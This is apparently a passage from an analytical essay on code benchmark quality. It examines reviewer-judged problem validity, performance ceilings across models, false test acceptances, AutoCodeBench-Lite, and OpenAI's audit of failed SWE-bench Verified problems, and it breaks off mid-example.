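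The experts judged 98.2% of the 113 problems valid and rejected two. According to Zheng and colleagues, the faults were mainly small ambiguities in the output format. With so few rejections, the formula for the margin of error is unreliable and gives an upper limit above 100%. The Wilson interval, which Zheng and colleagues recommend for small samples, runs from about 94% to 99.5%.

The experts agreed with each other 92.3% of the time. High agreement is expected when nearly all problems are valid. Two people who each rejected 1.8% of the problems at random would agree about 96% of the time. If the 92.3% refers to pairs of experts judging validity, the average expert must have rejected at least 3.9% of the problems, since in every disagreement one of the two rejected the problem. The final rejection rate of 1.8% would then depend on how the team settled disagreements, and a stricter rule would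 have produced a lower accuracy. The agreement rate may also cover only some of the problems, since the team reports over 30 hours of work in total, which fits one reading of each problem better than five.

Zheng and colleagues found more faults in a separate check of 115 problems that every model had failed, removing nine (7.8%) as invalid. The share of invalid problems across a whole benchmark can therefore understate how many of the models' failures come from bad problems.

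*SciCodePile* (Sun, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents 200 scientific programming tasks based on functions from public code repositories. A model wrote the tests. The team first read through all the tasks that ran successfully, and two reviewers then examined a random 40 of them in more detail. In 34 tasks, the tests fully matched the description. Six had minor issues, such as missing corner cases or overly permissive checks, and none had serious problems.

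Because the sample had only 40 tasks, the 95% interval around the 85% with fully matching tests is wide, from about 71% to 93%. None of the sampled tasks was seriously faulty, but some of the others could be. If 13 of the 200 tasks were seriously faulty, a random sample of 40 would still miss all 13 about one time in 20.

The two reviewers gave the same classification to 38 of the 40 tasks. Sun and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of about 0.92 for this. Kappa adjusts the agreement rate for the agreement that would arise by chance:

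κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The observed agreement is 95%. If both reviewers placed about 85% of the tasks in one category and 15% in the other, chance agreement is 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5%, and kappa is about 0.80. That is still good agreement, but the reported kappa does not seem to fit the counts.

High agreement between annotators does not show that they are right, because two annotators who read the same mistaken analysis are more likely to make the same mistake. AutoCodeBench does not report an agreement rate. A useful one would have to come from annotators who had not yet seen R1's analysis.

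### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The reviewers behind the three results answered different questions, so the results do not show that UniCode has the best problems and SciCodePile the worst.

| Review | Problems reviewed | Main question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues | Not reported | Are the tests correct, and do they stay within the description? | 87.6% yes |
| Zheng and colleagues | 113 of 492 | Is the problem valid? | 98.2% yes |
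| Sun and colleagues | 40 of 200 | Do the tests cover what the description asks for? | 85% fully, 15% with minor issues |

AutoCodeBench's annotators looked for tests that were too strict, while SciCodePile's reviewers looked mainly for tests that were too lenient. The six SciCodePile tasks with minor issues might all have passed the AutoCodeBench review, which tolerated missing corner cases. SciCodePile would then score 100%, provided its tasks had no other faults.

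The problems may well have other faults. One example from Sun and colleagues requires a function that predicts properties of a DNA sequence using pre-trained models. To pass the tests, the program must load two files, `free_energy_coeffs.npy` and `model_intercept.npy`, but the description shown names neither. An AutoCodeBench annotator should reject this problem. The example is simplified, so the full task may name the files, but checking that the tests cover the description would not reveal whether it does. The omission matters for interpreting the scores because the best of the 15 models tested passed only 12.3% of the tasks on a single attempt.

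UniCode's 98.2% seems to reflect mostly how clear and consistent the problem statements are. Zheng and colleagues evaluated their test generator separately, on 80 existing problems with many known solutions, and its tests accepted 94.5% of the correct solutions. A problem can therefore have a clear statement and still have tests that reject some correct programs. Contest problems are also less prone to AutoCodeBench's most common fault, because a contest program usually reads its input and prints an answer in a stated format, so the solver does not have to guess a function's name.

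Ranking the three benchmarks would require one group of reviewers to apply the same rules to a shuffled sample of problems from all three.

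## The performance ceiling: the share of problems that any model solves

AutoCodeBench's performance ceiling is the share of its problems that at least one tested model solves. In the version published at ICLR, the ceiling is 75.3%, while the best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 55.4%. The ceiling depends on which models people test and how many attempts they allow. Chou and colleagues compared problem accuracy with a figure of 66.9%, which is lower than the ceiling in their main results.

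### Computing the ceiling

Suppose a benchmark has N problems, and let S₁, S₂, …, Sₘ be the sets of problems that m models solve. Then

ceiling = |S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₘ| / N,

where the numerator is the number of problems in at least one of the sets. Here is an example with three models and six problems.

| Problem | Model A | Model B | Model C | Solved by any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | yes |
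| 2 | pass | pass | fail | yes |
| 3 | pass | pass | fail | yes |
| 4 | pass | fail | fail | yes |
| 5 | fail | fail | pass | yes |
| 6 | fail | fail | fail | no |
| Share solved | 67% | 50% | 33% | 83% |

Models A and B together have a ceiling of 67%, the same as A alone, because B solves no problem that A fails. Adding C, the weakest model, raises the ceiling to 83%. A weak model that solves problems the others fail can therefore raise the ceiling more than a strong model that solves mostly the same problems as the others.

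Based on the percentages for the 20 languages in AutoCodeBench, at least one model solved 2,952 of the 3,920 problems, leaving 968 unsolved. Claude Opus 4.1 solved about 2,170 in its reasoning mode. Other models, or Opus 4.1 without reasoning, solved the rest of the 2,952, about 780.

Chou and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign that the models have complementary strengths, and they note that no model is best in every language. However, specialisation by language explains very little of the difference. Using the best model for each language (GPT-5 for Python, o3 for Rust, Grok-4 for Ruby and so on) would give an average score of 56.4%, only one point more than Opus 4.1 alone. Nearly all of the difference comes from models solving different problems within the same language. In PHP, for instance, the best score was 36.2%, but the models together solved 53.8%.

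Some of this must reflect real differences in skill. Some is probably chance, because the scores are based on a single attempt per problem.

### More attempts and lucky passes

Like pass@k, the ceiling counts a problem as solved if at least one attempt passes, but it pools attempts by different models instead of the repeated attempts by one model that pass@k usually describes. On the data science benchmark *DSCodeBench* (2025), for example, allowing three attempts instead of one raised GPT-4o's score from 20.2% to 23.9%. When Chou and colleagues let three models attempt AutoCodeBench problems up to ten times, their scores rose at similar rates.

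If the attempts at a problem are independent and have chances p₁, p₂, …, pₖ of passing, the chance that the problem counts as solved is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ).

Averaging this over all problems gives the expected ceiling. Another attempt, from a new model or one already in the group, can never lower it. The main table in the AutoCodeBench preprint lists 45 model configurations, counting a model with and without reasoning as two. If each had a 2% chance of solving a given problem, the problem would have about a 60% chance of counting as solved, even though no model could solve it reliably.

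As the number of attempts grows, the ceiling approaches the share of problems that at least one model has any chance of passing. That share includes underspecified problems whose missing requirement a model could guess, such as the name `february_days`. A high ceiling from many attempts is therefore weaker evidence of ability than the same ceiling from a few.

Chou and colleagues also gave models the error messages from the sandbox and let them revise their programs three times. DeepSeek-V3 improved from 48.1% to 59.7%, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B improved from 35.8% to 47.4%, with most of Qwen's gain coming from the first revision.

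Passes of this kind should not count towards the ceiling when the aim is to find problems that models can solve from the description alone. Error messages from the grading tests can supply what a faulty description left out. An error about an undefined `february_days`, for example, gives the model the missing name.

### Repeated attempts with imperfect tests

False acceptances affect the ceiling more than they affect a single model's score, because a problem counts as solved if even one model's wrong solution passes. Occasional false rejections matter much less, since another correct solution will probably pass. They lower the ceiling only when the tests reject every correct solution, as might happen if the tests require an error message that the description never mentions.

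To see how quickly false acceptances accumulate, suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a hard problem correctly, and the tests have the error rates from Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, rejecting 24% of correct solutions and accepting 8.5% of wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 0.76% chance of being correct and passing, and an 8.4% chance of being wrong and passing.

| Attempts | Chance that any solution passes | Chance that a correct solution passes |
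|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 61.8% | 7.3% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 53.4% |

After ten attempts, the problem will probably count as solved, but the model has probably not produced a correct solution that passes. Under these assumptions, only about 8% of passing solutions are correct. More attempts produce more passing solutions, but the share that is correct stays the same.

People who use repeated sampling in practice also have to choose which program to keep. *ACES* (2026) ranks candidate programs using tests that models wrote. It reports separate results for tasks with both correct and incorrect candidates, because ranking can't change whether the chosen program is correct when all the candidates are right or all are wrong.

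The calculation above assumes that false acceptances are independent and equally likely on every problem. This cannot be true of AutoCodeBench at a rate of 8.5%, because with 45 wrong submissions to each problem, about 98% of problems would count as solved through false acceptances alone. For a quarter of the problems to remain unsolved, the rate would have to be about 3% or lower.

False acceptances are concentrated in problems with weak tests. Once such a problem counts as solved, further false acceptances on it do not change the ceiling. False acceptances can therefore raise the ceiling by at most the share of problems whose tests accept a wrong solution that some model submits. Reviewers could check for this without estimating an average error rate by reading the passing solutions to problems that only one model solved, because a single false acceptance is enough to make such a problem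 count as solved when it isn't.

### Three ceilings for the same six languages

The paper's two versions contain three different sets of ceilings for the six languages that people reviewed, all apparently for the same 1,133 problems.

| Source of the ceiling | Python | C++ | Java | JavaScript | Go | Shell | Mean | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy comparison, both versions | 61.7% | 71.5% | 76.1% | 58.2% | 65.4% | 68.6% | 66.9% | 758 |
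| Main results, August 2025 preprint | 63.3% | 74.7% | 78.7% | 59.2% | 69.1% | 70.7% | 69.3% | 785 |
| Main results, ICLR version | 65.3% | 75.8% | 80.9% | 60.9% | 71.7% | 72.9% | 71.3% | 807 |

The numbers of solved problems in the last column are calculated from the percentages and the number of problems in each language. Even in the preprint, the accuracy comparison used a lower ceiling than the main results. Chou and colleagues most likely made the comparison early, with fewer models, and did not update it. The ICLR version repeats the old figures, although its main results imply a ceiling of 71.3%, which would reduce the gap from 20.7 points to about 16.3.

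At the original ceiling of 66.9%, no model had solved 375 of the 1,133 problems. Models later passed 49 of those, or 13%, assuming that the team kept the same problems and grading. Those 49 were therefore possible to pass, though some of the passes could be false acceptances.

The ceiling across all 20 languages changed little between the two versions. The preprint reports an overall ceiling of 74.8%, but its figures for individual languages imply 74.3%, or 2,912 solved problems. The ICLR version has 2,952, an increase of 40. The best single score rose by three points, from Claude Opus 4's 52.4% to Claude Opus 4.1's 55.4%. Earlier models had therefore already solved most of the problems that Claude Opus 4.1 solved and Claude Opus 4 did not.

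The ICLR table adds eight configurations, including GPT-5 and two of Claude Opus 4.1, but leaves out 11 that were in the preprint. Replacing models can lower a ceiling, as replacing model C in the small example with a copy of A would. The ceiling did not fall in any of the 20 languages, so the team probably still counted problems solved by the models it left out. Anyone reproducing the ceiling would need the results of every model that contributed to it, including those missing from the table.

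### AutoCodeBench-Lite

Chou and colleagues also used the models' results to make a smaller benchmark, AutoCodeBench-Lite. They discarded problems that models had passed fewer than two times in total. From the rest, they selected the 1,586 with the fewest passes. This removed the problems that almost no model solved and those that most models solved.

Every problem in Lite has at least two passes, so its ceiling is 100% by construction. Comparing that ceiling with problem accuracy would not show whether the problems are valid.

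Lite separates models more clearly than the full benchmark, as intended. Claude Opus 4.1 outscored Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by 19.6 points on the full benchmark (55.4% against 35.8%) and by 32.9 points on Lite (69.9% against 37.0%).

Requiring two passes should remove most unsolvable problems. If the tests require an exact sentence that appears nowhere in the description, two models are unlikely to produce it. But the rule also removes valid problems that are too hard for the tested models. In the small example, it would remove problems 4, 5 and 6. Problem 4 might be valid but solvable only by the strongest model, and a better model might solve problem 6 next year.

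Problems that remain in Lite may still be invalid. The rule does not help remove problems with weak tests, because weak tests make two passes easier to get. A mislabelled problem can also remain if two models make the same mistake as the reference solution.

The two passes may not be independent either. On their project page, Chou and colleagues describe Lite as containing problems solved by at least two models, but the requirement in the papers is at least two passes. Both passes could come from one model if the team counted its reasoning and non-reasoning modes separately, as in the results tables. Passes by two different models can also be related. Of the 45 configurations in the preprint, 17 were Qwen models, which may share training data and make similar mistakes. Requiring passes from two companies' models would be a stronger check, although it would still not catch weak tests.

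Choosing problems by their results also slightly favors the models used to choose them. A problem may qualify because one of those models passed it by luck, and that pass then counts towards the model's score on Lite. A newer model gets no such benefit, and it gets no credit for solving problems that none of the earlier models solved, because Lite excludes them. The number of Lite problems in each language is the same in both versions of the paper, so the team seems to have fixed the selection before adding GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. If so, Lite contains none of the 40 problems newly solved in the ICLR version.

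This effect seems modest, since Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 still took the top two places. But it will grow as models improve, and it makes Lite better for comparing models similar in ability to the original group than for measuring how far new models have advanced.

### The ceiling describes 2025 models

The newest dated model in the ICLR table is a September 2025 version of Kimi K2. The 75.3% ceiling therefore describes only 2025 models, and the leading models of 2026 would probably solve some of the remaining 968 problems.

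Newer models score much higher than older ones on *3DCodeEdit* (2026), which tests whether models can edit programs that produce 3D objects. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 45.7% on AutoCodeBench, scored 15.7% on this benchmark. Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in September 2026, scored 57.7%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 67.6%. The tasks differ too much from AutoCodeBench's for these results to be used to estimate a new ceiling, but they indicate that the old ceiling is a poor guide to what current models can do.

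Scores on *AutoCodeBench-V2* would not update the ceiling either, because that benchmark is a smaller, refined set of problems. The direct way to update it would be to run several 2026 models on the original 3,920 problems, with the old tests and one attempt per problem, and add their passes to the earlier results. Reviewers could then check whether the solutions to the newly solved problems are correct or only pass because the tests are faulty.

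## What the gap between accuracy and ceiling shows

The gap between problem accuracy and the performance ceiling gives a minimum for the share of problems that are valid but unsolved. At least 62.5% of the unsolved problems in the six reviewed languages are valid by AutoCodeBench's published figures, and the later ceiling lowers this minimum to about 57%. Most of the unsolved problems are therefore hard rather than broken, if the reviewers caught enough of the faults. The result is much weaker for Java, where about ten reviewer errors could account for the whole gap.

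### Deriving the minimum

Each problem is either valid or faulty, and it is either solved by at least one model or unsolved. Problem accuracy, a, is the share of problems that are valid and solved plus the share that are valid and unsolved. The ceiling, u, is the share that are valid and solved plus the share that are faulty and solved. Subtracting u from a cancels the valid and solved problems:

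a − u = (valid and unsolved) − (faulty and solved).

No share can be negative, so if a is larger than u, the share of valid and unsolved problems is at least a − u. It cannot exceed a, the share of all valid problems, or 1 − u, the share of all unsolved ones. Therefore

max(0, a − u) ≤ valid and unsolved ≤ min(a, 1 − u).

An accuracy of 87.6% and a ceiling of 66.9% mean that between 20.7% and 33.1% of the problems are valid and unsolved. The table shows the two extreme cases, which fit the published figures equally well.

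| Group of problems | If models solved no faulty problem | If models solved every faulty problem |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and solved | 66.9% | 54.5% |
| Valid and unsolved | 20.7% | 33.1% |
| Faulty and solved | 0% | 12.4% |
| Faulty and unsolved | 12.4% | 0% |

Since 33.1% of all problems are unsolved, at least 20.7/33.1, or 62.5%, of the unsolved problems are valid. The general formula for this minimum is (a − u)/(1 − u).

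The true values are probably closer to those in the first column, because AutoCodeBench's reviewers mostly looked for faults that make tests reject correct programs, and models seldom pass such problems. But some models will have guessed a missing name or made the same mistake as the reference solution. If they solved a quarter of the faulty problems this way, 23.8% of all problems would be valid and unsolved.

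The same calculation works for a single model. Claude Opus 4 solved 44.6% of the problems in these languages, 43.0 points below the accuracy of the problems. It failed 55.4%, so at least 77.6% of its failures were on valid problems. This minimum is higher than the one for the ceiling, but it supports a weaker conclusion because other models solved some of the problems that Opus 4 failed.

Chou and colleagues describe the 43.0 points as the room for improvement left after removing the noise. But removing the faulty problems would also reduce the number of problems the score is divided by. Opus 4 would then score between 36.8% and 50.9%, depending on how many faulty problems it had passed, so it failed at least 49.1% of the valid problems.

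If the reviewers read the same problems that the models attempted, these limits are unnecessary. The team could match each reviewer's verdict with the models' results and count the valid, unsolved problems, but the paper reports only the totals.

### The later ceiling and the six languages

The ceiling in the main results of the ICLR version is about 71.3%. This narrows the gap to about 16.3 points and lowers the share of unsolved problems that must be valid to about 57%. The table gives the figures for each language.

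| Language | Accuracy | Original gap (points) | Later ceiling | Later gap (points) | Valid share of unsolved problems, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 83.5% | 21.8 | 65.3% | 18.2 | 52% |
| C++ | 88.0% | 16.5 | 75.8% | 12.2 | 50% |
| Java | 86.0% | 9.9 | 80.9% | 5.1 | 27% |
| JavaScript | 89.0% | 30.8 | 60.9% | 28.1 | 72% |
| Go | 86.0% | 20.6 | 71.7% | 14.3 | 51% |
| Shell | 93.3% | 24.7 | 72.9% | 20.4 | 75% |
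| All six | 87.6% | 20.7 | 71.3% | 16.3 | 57% |

The last column uses the later ceiling. In JavaScript and Shell, at least seven in ten unsolved problems are valid. In Python, C++ and Go, only about half are guaranteed to be valid. In Java, up to 73% of the unsolved problems could be faulty.

Models solved 152 of the 188 Java problems, and an accuracy of 86.0% means that about 162 are valid, so the gap is about ten problems. In JavaScript, the gap is about 52 of 184 problems.

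Sampling error could also account for the Java gap, but the paper does not report how many problems the reviewers read. If they read fewer than about 90 of the 188 Java problems, the 95% margin of error for the accuracy would be larger than 5.1 points. If they read all 188, the accuracy for the benchmark itself would have no sampling error.

Conclusions about the pipeline, including problems it has not yet produced, also have to allow for chance in the ceiling. If the accuracy and the ceiling came from separate samples of about 190 Java problems each, the margin of error for the gap would be about 7.5 points, so the true Java gap could easily be zero. The JavaScript gap is far too large for sampling error of this size to explain.

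### When the score is higher than the accuracy

The same equation gives a limit in the other direction. If u is larger than a, the right-hand side must be negative, so some faulty problems have been solved. This also holds for one model's score, s. With f for the faulty share, 1 − a, the result is

faulty and passed ≥ s + f − 1.

For example, suppose 30 out of 100 problems are faulty and a model passes 80. Only 70 problems are valid, so at least 10 of the passes are on faulty ones. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, so a model that scored above about 70% on that benchmark would have to be passing some broken tasks.

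A model score above the problem accuracy is a warning because solving the problems judged valid can't account for all the passes. The tests may be too weak to reject the model's wrong solutions. The model may have guessed what the description left out, made the same error as the benchmark's makers, or seen the tests or reference solutions during training. The reviewers may also have been too strict and rejected valid problems.

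Correcting the faulty problems can help distinguish between these explanations. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes such a test for benchmarks in which models choose the meaning of a word in a sentence. If a model has memorised the published answers, correcting the wrong ones should lower its accuracy on those items, because it will keep giving the old answers. For a code benchmark, an evaluator could correct the expected outputs and run the model again. In the mislabelled leap-year problem, a model that had memorised the old answer would still return 29 days for February 1900.

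However, a model that fails after the correction has not necessarily seen the answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which looks for labelling errors in patterns of model answers, warns that a model may follow the same labelling rule as the benchmark for other reasons. For example, a model can use the careless leap-year rule without having seen the problem. The paper recommends checking for overlap with public benchmark data when a model agrees unusually often with reference answers that stronger, independent models reject.

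A score below the accuracy does not rule out any of these explanations, because the formula only shows when a model must have passed some faulty problems. A model that scores 44.6% on AutoCodeBench could in principle have passed all of the faulty problems, which make up 12.4% of the total.

The ceiling is higher than 87.6% in four of AutoCodeBench's languages: Elixir (97.5%), Kotlin (90.5%), Racket (88.9%) and C# (88.4%). Nobody reviewed the problems in these languages, so their accuracy is unknown. If Elixir's accuracy were also 87.6%, models would have solved at least 20 faulty problems out of its 198. A simpler explanation is that the Elixir problems are more accurate, since the difficulty filter left in many easy ones.

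### Wrong labels as a limit on scores

Researchers use a similar comparison on labelled datasets to decide whether wrong labels or weak models are holding scores down. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when someone speaking Tamil on the phone has finished their turn, has an estimated label accuracy of 97.1%. Its creators call this a label-noise ceiling, because a model that scored much higher would have to agree with some of the labellers' errors. Their best model scored 86.13%, about 11 points lower, so they concluded that label quality was not limiting the model.

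The formula used for AutoCodeBench implies that at least 79% of that model's apparent errors are real. The 97.1% is uncertain because it comes from one person who listened to 197 short clips, and three of that person's labels turned out to be wrong. The researchers therefore treat the figure as an estimate, not a hard limit.

If each item has exactly one right answer and a share f of the labels is wrong, a perfect model scores exactly 1 − f. It matches every correct label and disagrees with every wrong one. An imperfect model can match a wrong label by making a mistake. With two possible labels, and if a model's mistakes are unrelated to the labelling errors, a model that is right with probability q has an expected score of

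q(1 − f) + (1 − q)f.

When f is below one half, the expected score is highest at q = 1, so a model cannot be expected to exceed 1 − f unless its mistakes tend to fall on the same items as the labellers' mistakes. A score well above this limit therefore suggests that the model and the labels share a source of error, although a model could also exceed the limit by luck on a small number of items.

Problem accuracy is a less exact limit for code. A perfect programmer passes every valid problem but may also pass some faulty ones. A problem with weak tests accepts a correct program, and a programmer can sometimes guess the function name that an underspecified problem omits. If a perfect programmer passes a share g of the faulty problems, the highest expected score is

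a + fg.

For the six reviewed languages, this is 87.6% if g is zero and 90.7% if g is one quarter, so a score slightly above 87.6% would be less suspicious than one slightly above the limit in a classification task. If reviewers also rejected problems for weak tests, g could be much larger, and a perfect solver could legitimately score well above the problem accuracy.

### Assumptions behind the AutoCodeBench comparison

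The most doubtful assumption is that the reviewers were right. Suppose that they approved every valid problem and also a share m of the faulty ones. The gap then disappears when

m = (a − u)/(1 − u),

where a is the accuracy they measured. This is the same expression as the guaranteed valid share of the unsolved problems, so the last column of the language table has a second use: it shows what share of the faulty problems the reviewers would have to miss before the guarantee disappeared. For all six languages together this is 57%, and for Java it is 27%.

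The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment misjudged 51% of incorrect assertions, close to the 57% miss rate at which the gap would disappear. If AutoCodeBench's reviewers missed 51% of faulty problems, true accuracy would be 74.7% and the gap only 3.4 points. Only 12% of the unsolved problems would then be guaranteed to be valid. With a miss rate of 30%, the guarantee would be 38%. The reviewers probably missed less than 51%, because missing names are easier to spot than wrong outputs, but AutoCodeBench's paper gives no direct evidence of their error rate. If they also rejected some valid problems, the true gap would be larger than these figures.

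Accuracy and the ceiling also have to be measured on the same problems. AutoCodeBench's overall ceiling of 75.3% covers 20 languages, but its accuracy of 87.6% covers only six, so subtracting one from the other would be a mistake. Models solved about 77.0% of the problems in the 14 translated languages. If accuracy there were at or below about 77.0%, the guarantee would disappear for those languages, and a review that left them out could easily have missed the problem.

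A smaller mismatch within the six languages matters less. If the team dropped 67 problems after the review, as seems to be the case from the percentages, the gap with the later ceiling would be about 16 to 22 points, so the original conclusion would still hold.

One estimate of faults covers all 20 languages. Chou and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a later DeepSeek model, to check the 1,745 problems that Claude Opus 4.1 failed. It classified 538 as having faulty descriptions or tests and the other 1,207 as valid and difficult. No model had solved 968 of the benchmark's problems, all of which should be among Opus 4.1's failures. Even if all 538 faulty problems were among those 968, the remaining 430 (44%) would be valid.

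This supports the claim that many hard problems are valid, but it also casts doubt on the human estimate. If 87.6% of the whole benchmark were valid, it would contain about 486 faulty problems. The model flagged 538 among Opus 4.1's failures alone. Perhaps the translated problems have more faults, or the human reviewers missed some, or the model mistook Opus 4.1's errors for faults in the tests. The paper does not report a human check of the model's judgements.

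In 73 of the failures, the model found both unreasonable tests and an error in Opus 4.1's logic, so correcting the tests alone would not be enough for Opus 4.1 to pass those problems.

Chou and colleagues give Opus 4.1 a score of 64.3% after excluding the 538 problems. This is a maximum, because the calculation keeps every problem that Opus 4.1 passed, including any faulty ones, and removing those would lower the score.

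Tests that accept wrong programs are a limited threat to the comparison. They raise the ceiling and shrink the gap, so the gap understates how many problems no model has really solved. Weak tests can't explain a failure either. If the tests demand only what the description requires, a program that fails them is wrong, even if other wrong programs would pass.

For this reason, the reviewers' decision to accept weak tests suits an argument about failures, but not a claim that the problems are strictly valid. If 20 of every 100 problems had weak tests and no other fault, strict accuracy would be 67.6%, below the later ceiling. The comparison would no longer guarantee that some unsolved problems are strictly valid, although most of the failures would still be genuine.

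Finally, a model can fail a valid problem because of how the benchmark runs its code. OpenAI's o3 solved 22.0% of the Go problems and GPT-5 solved 45.0%, although their overall scores were 51.1% and 53.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 24.6% of the Rust problems, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 36.2%. Differences in programming ability seem unlikely to explain either result. The models may have differed in whether they repeated definitions already given in the description, as in the `TreeNode` example. Such habits affect the ceiling less than a single model's score, because only one model needs to format its code suitably for a problem to be solved.

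### Large gaps and useful skills

A large gap shows that a benchmark contains valid problems that models fail, but those problems may not be worth solving. For example, a benchmark could require programs to follow 50 arbitrary formatting rules, all stated clearly and tested correctly. If every problem were valid and every model failed all of them, the gap would be 100 points, but the scores might still be a poor measure of which models can write good software.

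Even tests based on real software projects measure only part of what developers want. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares SWE-bench's automatic grader with the judgement of maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts. The grader passes all the reference solutions, but the maintainers would have accepted only 68% of them. Better prompting could probably fix many of the models' remaining problems with code quality and project standards, so METR does not conclude that models are incapable of writing acceptable changes. The accuracy gap does not include any such judgement of code quality.

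The gap also depends on how many easy problems the makers include. If they doubled the set of 1,133 reviewed problems by adding valid ones that every model solves, accuracy would rise from 87.6% to 93.8%, and the ceiling from 71.3% to about 85.7%. The gap would halve to about 8 points, although the hard problems would be the same. The guaranteed valid share of the unsolved problems would stay at 57%, so it is a better figure for comparing benchmarks or languages.

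AutoCodeBench's difficulty filter, by contrast, widens the gap by removing easy problems, without adding any hard ones. It removed 25.1% of the Python problems. If all of those were valid and stronger models could solve them, this step alone widened the Python gap by about a third.

This also complicates comparisons between languages. *AutoCodeBench: When LLMs Generate Code Benchmarks* (2026), a published critique of the benchmark, argues that equal numbers of problems per language do not mean equal difficulty, partly because the difficulty filter is weak in Elixir. It also questions whether translated problems represent the work that Elixir programmers do. Its argument is a good reason not to treat a large gap in one language as a sign of better problems, though the critique does not call the benchmark unreliable.

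### Why a small gap is ambiguous

The gap is the difference between the share of problems that are unsolved and the share that are faulty, so it can be small even when both shares are large. With the later ceiling, Java has 36 unsolved problems and about 26 faulty ones. If models have solved none of the faulty problems, only about ten of the unsolved problems are valid. If models have solved all the faulty problems, all 36 unsolved problems are valid. The gap is about five points in both cases, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining failures come from faults.

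A small gap can also mean that models have solved nearly every problem. Elixir has only five unsolved problems, so its gap cannot exceed 2.5 points, even if every problem is valid. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that when models have solved most of a benchmark and may have seen parts of it in training, much of the useful information comes from the few still-difficult problems they have not seen. Overall accuracy is then a poor guide, because a few faults among those problems can matter more than hundreds of valid problems that every model solves. Reviewing Elixir's five unsolved problems one by one would take little time.

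For larger sets, neither the accuracy nor the ceiling helps to decide which unsolved problems to check first. Both are totals, so they would be the same whichever unsolved problems were the faulty ones. The Java figures, for example, give no reason to suspect any one of the 36 unsolved problems more than another.

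## Using model failures to find broken problems

Reviewers can look for broken problems in a benchmark by starting with the ones that strong models keep failing. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified and found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems it selected, which means at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark is faulty. Models can now do much of this reviewing for less than a dollar per problem, though they sometimes misclassify another model's mistake as a fault in the problem. The method also misses faults in problems that models pass, because reviewers never check those.

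### From a failure to a diagnosis

An evaluator runs one or more strong models several times on every problem and lists the problems they rarely or never solve. A reviewer then reads the description, the tests, the failed programs and the error messages. If a failed program did everything the description required, the verifier is wrong. If it did not, the reviewer still has to check whether the description gave a solver enough information to write a correct program.

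The failed programs make faults much easier to spot. For example, the tests in one version of the leap-year problem wrongly expect 29 days for February 1900. A reviewer who reads only the tests may miss the error, but after seeing that five models' programs all returned 28, they only have to check whether 1900 was a leap year.

Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, applied this approach to 865 problems from four code benchmarks. Six models attempted each problem once, and all six failed on 114 of them. The team read each of those 114 problems, along with the models' programs and the failed tests. In a HumanEval problem about nested brackets, every model mistook the task for the familiar exercise of checking whether brackets balance, so the models were at fault. In BigCodeBench's hard subset, which supplied 76 of the 114, many problem descriptions left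 out details that the tests required. For example, models had to choose column names for an output file, and the tests rejected their choices.

The team also measured how complicated the reference solutions were. In LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, models failed more often when the solution was longer and more complex. In BigCodeBench's hard subset, the relationship was weak and not statistically significant, as one would expect if missing details, rather than difficulty, caused many of the failures.

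One attempt per model is weak evidence for putting a problem on such a list. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem will fail a single attempt 95% of the time, but it will fail 64 attempts in a row only about 4% of the time. More attempts help separate problems a model cannot solve from ones it solves occasionally. The cutoff also matters. If a problem is listed unless the model passes all 64 attempts, a problem the model solves 99% of the time will still be listed about half the time.

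How many of the listed problems are faulty depends on how good the models are. Let f be the faulty share of the benchmark, b the share of faulty problems that models fail, and h the share of valid problems that they fail. The faulty share of the failed problems is then

fb / (fb + (1 − f)h).

The table uses AutoCodeBench's 12.4% for f and assumes that models fail 90% of the faulty problems.

| Valid problems that models fail (h) | Faulty share of all failed problems |
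|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 25% | 34% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 2% | 86% |

As models improve, they solve more of the valid problems, so faulty problems make up a larger share of their failures. Reviewing failures is therefore most productive when a benchmark is nearly solved.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was already a cleaned-up benchmark. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three reading each one, and kept 500. By early 2026, the best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the problems.

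OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark and selected the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently. It does not give the cutoff for "consistently". At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked any issue that an engineer flagged.

| Finding | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce implementation details that the description does not require | 35.5% | 49 |
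| Tests check functions that the description does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Any material fault | 59.4% | 82 |

The problem counts are calculated from the percentages. OpenAI counted a fault as material if it made the problem extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. The reviewers found no such fault in the other 56 problems, so o3 probably failed those because of its own limits.

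All 82 faulty problems had passed the 2024 review. The second review may have caught more partly because more engineers read each problem. If each engineer independently has a 50% chance of noticing a given fault, three engineers will all miss it one time in eight, and six will one time in 64. Sending every flag to a second team also limits the effect of an overzealous reviewer.

### The pylint and SymPy problems

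The description of the pylint problem is a user's request about pyreverse, which draws diagrams of Python code. The user gives the example of a class with a parameter declared as `a: str = None`. Pyreverse ignores the declared type, and the user would like to see "something like `a : String`" in the output.

A solver could satisfy this request by changing how pyreverse reads the code or how it writes the diagram. The project's developers happened to put part of their solution in a new helper function, `get_annotation`, and one of the test files imports it with this line:

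```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

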